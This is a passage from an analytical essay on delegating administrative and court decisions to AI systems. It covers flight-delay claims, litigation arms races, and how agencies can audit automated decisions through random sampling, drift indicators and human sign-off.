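In February 2026 the government tried to streamline the Board much further with a rule requiring it to dismiss every appeal by an individual unless most of its members voted within 10 days to consider the case. The Board had 202,946 pending appeals in 2025. JURIST's *Justice Department’s rule on immigration appeals draws due process concerns* (2026) quotes the immigration lawyer Ian Seruelo's prediction that the rule would "simply shift the caseload" to the federal courts. On 8 March, the day before the rule was due to take effect, the District Court struck down much of it because the government had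 not first asked for public comments.

### Flight delays in Germany

Claims for delayed flights seem well suited to automation. A 2004 European Union regulation set fixed compensation for passengers of €250, €400 or €600, depending mainly on distance. The EU's Court of Justice later extended it to passengers who arrive at least three hours late. A computer can look up the distance and the delay, and nobody has to assess how much the passenger suffered.

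In Germany, everyone involved handles these claims in a standardised way. Passengers can type a flight number into the website of a claims company such as Flightright, which checks it against flight data and pursues the airline in return for a share of any compensation. Airlines reply with stock paragraphs. The local court in Frankfurt, home of Germany's busiest airport, tested its drafting tool Frauke on these cases.

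Even with an exact three-hour limit, some cases have required a court to decide when a flight arrives. In 2014 the Court of Justice considered a Germanwings plane that touched down 2 hours and 58 minutes late and reached its parking position 3 hours and 3 minutes late. The court ruled that a flight arrives when the crew opens the first door, so the passenger was entitled to compensation.

The exception has caused more trouble. Airlines don't have to pay if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the delay and they couldn't have avoided it by taking all reasonable measures, which is a standard inside a rule. The Court of Justice has held that a collision with a bird is extraordinary, but that most technical faults are not, nor was a wildcat strike by an airline's own staff after a surprise restructuring. Each ruling settles a group of cases and shifts the argument to another question. Once everybody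 knows that bird strikes count, for example, the parties argue about whether the airline could have found a replacement plane sooner.

Under Priest and Klein's model, the court should mostly see disputes about the exception, since airlines have little to gain by fighting when the delay is certain and the cause was a broken pump. But an airline may refuse valid claims anyway if enough passengers give up. If 1,000 passengers are each owed €400 and 700 of them drop their claims after a refusal, the airline saves €280,000 and can spend part of it defending the other 300 cases. Many clear claims would then reach the court even though nobody disagrees about the likely result.

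Claims companies may also keep the caseload simple by turning away passengers with complicated claims. A company paid only when it wins has little reason to take on a missed connection between two airlines with conflicting records, particularly for a share of €250. If difficult claims stop arriving, a court could see only uniform ones and wrongly conclude that flight disputes are simple.

Frauke is a cautious response to this mixture, because a judge reads and decides each case before the software supplies any text. A passenger with an unusual claim therefore gets a person's attention, which delegation would not guarantee. Judgments may still become too standardised, since a busy judge can finish a case faster if its facts fit an existing paragraph.

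### More claims may mean more justice

Additional claims can be a burden, but a case that nobody contests may have been simple only because one side never turned up. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the extreme example of American debt collection, where the number of lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013 as technology helped companies buy old debts and sue cheaply. More than 70 per cent of the people they sue lose by default because they don't respond, even though many of the claims have no merit.

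When a defendant doesn't answer a debt claim, the court can enter a default judgment, which is about as simple a case as a computer can handle. If a chatbot helps her answer that she paid the debt in 2019, the case becomes harder and slower to decide, but the result is more likely to be right. New York has a tick-box form for such answers, but one of the boxes is for "laches", a doctrine about unreasonable delay that few people have heard of. Upsolve, a non-profit, trained volunteers to explain the form and then had to fight the state over whether that was unauthorised legal practice. AI systems that give the same help face similar uncertainty.

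Cohen-Sasson adds that people can value being heard even if they lose, and that more people will win if claims rise and the success rate holds steady. If 1,000 more people sue and 5 per cent of them succeed, 50 people get a remedy they would not otherwise have had. The other 950 lose, after both they and the people they sued have spent time and perhaps money on the case. There is little sign that the poorest plaintiffs have gained most. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose court fees were waived because they couldn't afford them fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release.

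The access argument is strongest when individuals face a company or an agency that already files or decides cases in bulk. Such organizations have been able to automate their side cheaply for years, and AI lets individuals catch up. The argument is weaker when individuals can file in bulk, since a tenant or a small business may have to respond.

### An arms race of legal work

Curl and colleagues doubt that cheaper legal work will make justice cheaper. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and briefs, from what clients want, such as winning or settling. In a dispute, winning depends largely on doing better than the other side. If both sides use AI to produce ten times as many arguments, neither gains an advantage, but there are ten times as many arguments to read.

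A standard model from the economics of contests shows how cheaper legal work could give judges more to read. Suppose two sides fight over $5,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total legal work. Each side does best by spending a quarter of the amount at stake, or $1,250, whatever a unit of work costs. If AI cuts the price of a unit from $50 to $5, each side buys 250 units instead of 25. Each still spends $1,250 and has an even chance of winning, but the judge has ten times as much to read.

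Curl and colleagues' main precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side must give the other relevant documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but there were far more documents to search, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by demanding too many or by burying the useful ones. Large American companies reported that their average spending on major litigation rose from $66 million a year in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. One association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for each page used at trial. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence is limited and doesn't show that digital documents caused the increase.

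Their argument also counts against the prediction that AI will send more disputes to trial. The customer and the builder went to trial because AI had made trial cheap. If an arms race uses up the savings, a trial still costs them $3,500, and they will settle unless their estimates differ by more than 60 points. So AI could bring courts many more cases with modest files, or about as many cases as now with enormous files. It is less likely to increase the number of cases and the size of the files for the same kind of dispute, although people may file because filing is cheap and only then discover what it costs to continue.

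Early figures from the legal market are inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest American law firms' revenue grew by 13 per cent in 2025, although the hours they billed hardly rose. Their prices have clearly not fallen, but flat hours could mean that lawyers are doing the same amount of work or that they are using AI to do much more in the same time.

In the contest model, winning depends only on work, so how far the argument applies to delegated decisions depends on whether more work can change the result. If a camera recorded a driver at 85 in a 70 zone, a 300-page submission would make no difference unless it showed that the camera was faulty. A claim for unemployment benefit has a similar limit if the agency gets the claimant's hours directly from the employer. But whether she had good cause to leave her job is open to argument, and both she and her former employer could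 keep producing arguments. An arms race is therefore most likely in the cases that triage is supposed to reserve for people.

That would put the greatest strain on the officials with the least time to spare. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase litigation between two and five times. They warn that judges might respond by taking longer, making it harder to sue or handing more work to assistants, as some courts did with debt cases. Arbel calculated that even if the United States gave its entire budget for civil legal aid to the federal courts, their capacity would grow by at most 30 per cent. Abramowicz hopes that cheaper legal work would let lawmakers rely more on standards, but this looks less likely if courts are short of capacity, because standards give both sides more to argue about.

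Courts and agencies can reduce the incentive to escalate by controlling what the parties may submit. Curl and colleagues suggest that judges could appoint neutral experts instead of letting each side hire its own, and manage the exchange of documents more closely. An official deciding the unemployment claim could ask the employer for the rota and the claimant for her reasons, and refuse to read a second round of arguments. But strict limits are safe only if the official asks the right questions. A claimant who has only one page and doesn't know which fact matters may leave out the one that would have won her case.

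## Checking whether delegated cases are still simple

An agency usually tests its AI system on claims filed before it began using the system. If later claims are harder, the system will keep treating them as simple until somebody notices. The easiest evidence to get is the appeals the agency already receives, but they are a poor guide to how often its decisions are wrong.

### What appeals leave out

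The problem is clear in Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for the extra costs of disability, where people make the decisions. Between 2021 and 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made 3.6 million initial decisions in England and Wales after an assessment. Claimants appealed against 7 per cent of these decisions and tribunals overturned 3 per cent of the total, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). But tribunals overturned 65 per cent of the decisions that reached a hearing.

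Neither the 3 per cent nor the 65 per cent is the share of decisions that were wrong. The lower figure leaves out everybody who gave up. Claimants have to ask DWP to reconsider before they can appeal, and only about a third of those who finished that step went on to appeal. The lower figure also leaves out the mistakes that DWP corrected itself, including those in the 19 per cent of appeals that it conceded before a hearing. The higher figure covers only people who persisted, and they probably had better cases than most.

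Reversal rates can also change when the quality of the original decisions stays the same. In 2019 DWP began contacting claimants for more evidence when it reconsidered a decision. The share of awards it changed rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December, though the first decisions may have been no worse than before.

The gap is even wider in American health insurance. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans for older and disabled people, and often require approval before treatment. In June 2024, 19 of these insurers refused 12 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed against 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the refusals appealed, according to the US health department inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization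 Denials* (2026). If all the unappealed refusals were right, about 17 per cent of all refusals were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 95 per cent of all refusals were wrong. The appeals data don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

Not every reversal proves that the original refusal was a mistake. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that the doctor may have left out a document the first time. Medicare Advantage insurers may also be more willing to reverse a refusal because an independent reviewer automatically checks any they uphold. They reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in 2025, compared with 47 and 43 per cent in two other markets without automatic review.

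People who win when they should have lost don't appeal. The US Department of Labor estimated from random audits that 14.41 per cent of unemployment benefit payments were improper in its 2024 reporting period. An agency that relied on claimants' appeals would have found almost none of these errors.

### Deciding a sample afresh

American states must audit unemployment decisions that nobody has challenged. Each week they draw random samples of paid and denied claims for independent investigators to check, according to the US Department of Labor. For denials, the investigators interview people again and collect new evidence. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a report for an American workers' rights group, gives the national results for 2023.

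| Reason for the denial | Denials that were wrong | Share of those that normal procedure could not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Past earnings or hours too low | 11.3% | 45% |
| Reason for leaving the job | 11.1% | 21% |
| Other, such as not looking for work | 12.9% | 38% |

States made mistakes about as often on earnings, a mostly mechanical question, as on why somebody left her job, which takes judgement, but the reasons differed. Wrong wage records accounted for 98 per cent of the errors in Georgia's denials based on earnings, and rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed them. In half of the wrongful denials over leaving a job, the agency had spotted the issue but handled it incorrectly.

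These investigators start from the existing file, so they know what the agency decided. An audit of a machine should hide the machine's answer, because an official who sees it may look for reasons to agree. The agency picks cases at random from everything the machine decided, including approvals. An official then decides each case as if it were new, can phone the claimant or the employer, and notes whether the case needed judgement. The agency compares the two answers only after the official has finished. If they differ, a second official decides which is right without knowing which came from the machine.

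The second official is essential when errors are rare. Suppose the machine gets 1.2 per cent of cases wrong and the auditors 2 per cent. In a sample of 515, the machine makes about 6 mistakes and the auditors about 10, so most of the disagreements come from the auditors' mistakes. Where a standard allows more than one answer, the agency should also have two officials decide some of the same cases, to learn how often they disagree.

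The agency also has to define an error before it starts counting. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of AI-written medical notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 per cent of the same notes. An agency that replaced its human auditors with software halfway through the year might see its measured error rate quadruple even if its decisions had not got worse.

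### How many cases to check

If a machine gets each case wrong with probability p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 per cent and 300 cases, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An agency that checks 300 cases and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 cases without an error.

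A perfect result in 300 cases says little about the complex ones. In the invented example of 10,000 cases, triage sent the machine 8,600, of which 50, or 0.58 per cent, were complex. A sample of 300 has a 17 per cent chance of containing none of them. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the agency needs

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0058) ≈ 515 cases

Checking a sample of 515 cases at $40 each would cost $20,600. The sample would contain only about three complex cases, and the machine decides most complex cases correctly. The agency would have to check about 1,290 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a complex one that the machine got wrong.

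Real audits are often smaller than this. In an example report from the US Department of Labor, 128 audited denials give an error rate of 11.55 per cent, plus or minus 5.95 points. That is precise enough to show that a state has a serious problem, but not to detect a two-point improvement since last year.

Auditors can find more complex cases by sampling where they are likely to be. If a warning flag picks out 1,000 of the 8,600 cases, including 40 of the 50 complex ones, a random sample of 74 flagged cases has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one complex case. But the flag can only detect problems that somebody anticipated. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the American food assistance programme, AI can flag data-entry errors but misses other kinds. The agency therefore also needs a random sample of unflagged cases. To calculate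 an overall rate, it has to weight the result from each sample by that group's share of the caseload.

Martin and colleagues call such regular random checks a "human alongside the loop". They point out that the checks also keep officials in practice, which matters if the agency ever has to start making the decisions itself again.

### What to watch between audits

An audit can show that the machine is deciding more complex cases without showing why. The agency can narrow down the cause by tracking five things from month to month.

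| What to track | People have adapted | Triage is faulty | The norm is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of claims | Shifts after people learn the criteria | Steady, or includes a new kind of claimant | Steady |
| Values near a threshold | Pile up on the favourable side | No pile-up | People just either side have the same needs |
| Escalations | Fall as claims come to look routine | Fall or hold steady while audits find more complex cases | Rise, with officials seeking the same exception |
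| Reversals | Follow the discovery of false or rearranged facts | Follow facts that the form never asked for | Rely on strained readings of the norm |
| New arguments | The same wording in many claims | Different stories from one group of people | One argument that keeps winning |

None of these signs is reliable by itself. A falling escalation rate may be good news, or it may mean that people have learned to make complex claims look simple. Claims that cluster just under a limit suggest that people are adapting to it, but the agency needs outside records to interpret them, as with Colombia's poverty score.

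The agency's own changes can produce the same patterns. Some American insurers exempt doctors from seeking approval if nearly all their past requests succeeded. KFF says these insurers may then report lower approval rates, because the easiest requests are no longer counted. In Britain, the share of disability decisions that DWP changed on reconsideration jumped in July 2021. The main reason was that DWP had changed the deadline for returning a form and automatically refused people who missed it, and many of them asked for reconsideration. An agency should keep a dated list of such changes beside its charts.

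A bad norm is the hardest of the three to recognise, because the machine may be applying it perfectly. Auditors who decide the cases afresh will reach the same results, so the measured error rate will be close to zero. The agency will learn about the problem only if it also asks auditors whether each result made sense. If they keep writing that a claimant missed the deadline because her child was in hospital, the agency has good evidence that the deadline is a bad norm, even if the machine is applying it correctly.

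A modest audit is enough to detect a large change. In the invented example, the complex share of the machine's cases rose from 0.58 to 5.6 per cent when people adapted. A sample of 515 cases would contain about 3 complex ones before the change and 29 after. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, recommends recording who can scrutinise a system and what triggers action. Here the trigger could be more than 10 complex cases, which would almost never happen by chance at the old rate. Fixing this number in advance makes it harder for managers to explain away a bad result.

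### Whether a reviewer would notice

Having a person approve every decision works only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. Many agencies would rather do this than check 515 of 8,600 decisions, because it seems safer.

Experts sometimes make serious mistakes by following AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

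A recent trial makes deference look less harmful. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93. But they had already been wrong without help in 81 of those 93, so the AI misled them in only 12. In another 477 diagnoses, they were wrong without the AI and right with it. The trial is good evidence for using AI as an assistant, but it gives little reason to expect reviewers to catch the AI's errors, because the pathologists mostly got the same cases wrong on their own.

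People also reject AI advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public, and both groups made this mistake more often than they followed wrong advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of deference in studies where experts did tasks similar to their actual work. Many of the results that showed strong deference came from online workers with no stake in the answer.

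An official who signs off thousands of decisions is an expert, but she works in conditions that make errors easy to miss. The first condition is that errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets as targets became less common. In one of the paper's studies, individuals missed over half of the targets when 10 per cent of items contained one, and pooling more people's answers didn't help. Errors are even rarer in the invented example, where the machine is wrong about 1 per cent of the time.

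Agreeing is also less work than disagreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants let more errors through when they had to supply the correction themselves. An official who can approve the machine's decision with a click, but must write a page of reasons to overrule it, has a similar incentive to agree. In the study, bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, which an agency might consider when choosing reviewers.

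Vigilance also fades quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. Straight after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident that nothing was wrong. Better software may not solve this problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people given a clearer display of an agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

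Human sign-off is most useful for the predicates that least need a person's judgement. An official can compare a date of birth with a birth certificate in seconds, but she can't check whether the machine was right to reject a tenant's account without hearing the tenant, which means doing the whole job again. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its examples from policing, argues that an organisation can't have both the time saved by automating analysis and the safety of human judgement over that analysis. That is too strong for quick checks like the date of birth.

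Suppose an official spends two minutes approving each of the 8,600 decisions and catches 30 of the machine's 106 errors. This takes her 287 hours. If deciding a case from scratch takes an hour, she could audit 287 cases in the same time, but she would find only three or four errors. Sign-off therefore corrects more mistakes in this example. But without an audit the agency can't tell whether she caught 30 errors or 3, and a claimant who sees her signature may believe that somebody considered the case properly. An agency that wants sign-off should audit the decisions after she has signed them, and could add some cases with known mistakes to those she reviews to see how many she finds.

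### When the cases are no longer simple

In the invented example, once people have adapted, the machine decides 8,100 cases a year, 450 of them complex. Officials decide 1,900 at $40 each. Suppose they have time for 2,000. Officials get 15 per cent of complex cases wrong, while the machine gets 40 per cent wrong, and they do no better than the machine on simple cases. The table compares four responses. Its last column shows how long a new case would wait after one year if the agency hired nobody.

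| Response | Extra cases for officials | Errors prevented | Cost per error prevented | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | 2,000 | 75 | about $1,070 | 11 months |
| Let people ask for an official, if they know their case is complex | 608 | 56 | about $430 | 3 months |
| Let people ask for an official, if they don't know | 810 | 11 | $2,880 | 4 months |
| Automate only favourable decisions | 3,240 | 45 | $2,880 | 19 months |
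| End the delegation | 8,100 | 113 | $2,880 | 4 years |

Moving the threshold here raises the share of complex cases that triage catches from 70 to 90 per cent, but also raises the share of simple cases sent to officials from 10 to 30 per cent. This is the quickest response, because the agency only has to change a setting. It suits faulty triage but works poorly against adaptation, because people can learn the new threshold as they learned the old one. The amount of human review needed also depends heavily on how well the AI system identifies when it is likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

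Letting people ask for an official is the cheapest response if half of those with complex cases ask and 5 per cent of the rest do, but it is among the most expensive if 10 per cent of each group ask. Claimants can choose well only if the agency tells them which facts the machine used and what it might have missed. Even then, people who don't appeal may not ask for an official either, so this response can't replace the audit.

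If the machine may only approve, as with Canada's visitor visas, officials have to decide every case that it would have refused. The table uses an assumed share of 40 per cent for each kind of case. This rule prevents only wrongful refusals, which are often the more harmful kind of error. Insurers seem to like the idea, and a group of them pledged in 2025 to give more approvals in real time by 2027. But people who have learned to make false claims look routine would still get their money, so the agency would have to audit approvals closely.

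Ending the delegation prevents the most errors, but it costs $2,880 per error prevented, so it is worthwhile only where mistakes do serious harm. The agency may also have to reopen old decisions, as Michigan did, and its experienced officials may have left. It could start by taking back only the type of case that the audit found to be going wrong.

These waits can undo the benefit of a human decision. A claimant with no income may accept a machine's refusal, or drop her claim, if an official won't look at it for 11 months. More staff help shorten the wait. According to Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, British ministers said that DWP had increased its decision-making resources while the median wait for a disability reconsideration fell from 87 days in October 2025 to 79 in January 2026. By April it was about 43 days.

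An agency might try to shorten the queue with a second AI that checks the first one's work and sends doubtful decisions back before an official sees them. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, modelled such a system mathematically. Screening helps when human reviewers are the bottleneck, but it can slow the whole system down when whoever has to redo the work is short of time. A machine can usually redo its work quickly, but if redoing it means asking a sick claimant for the same medical letter again, the agency has only replaced a wait for an official with a wait for the claimant.

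Rewriting the norm is the right response when the machine applies it correctly and the results are still bad. It can also reduce adaptation. If a benefit stops at 20 hours of work, somebody who works 21 gains the whole payment by reporting 19. If the payment instead falls a little with each hour, the same lie gains her very little. But then every claimant's exact hours affect her payment, so the agency needs accurate records for all claimants, not just those near the limit. Legislators also have to find time to pass the change and agree on who will lose by it. Until they do, the agency has to choose one of the other responses.
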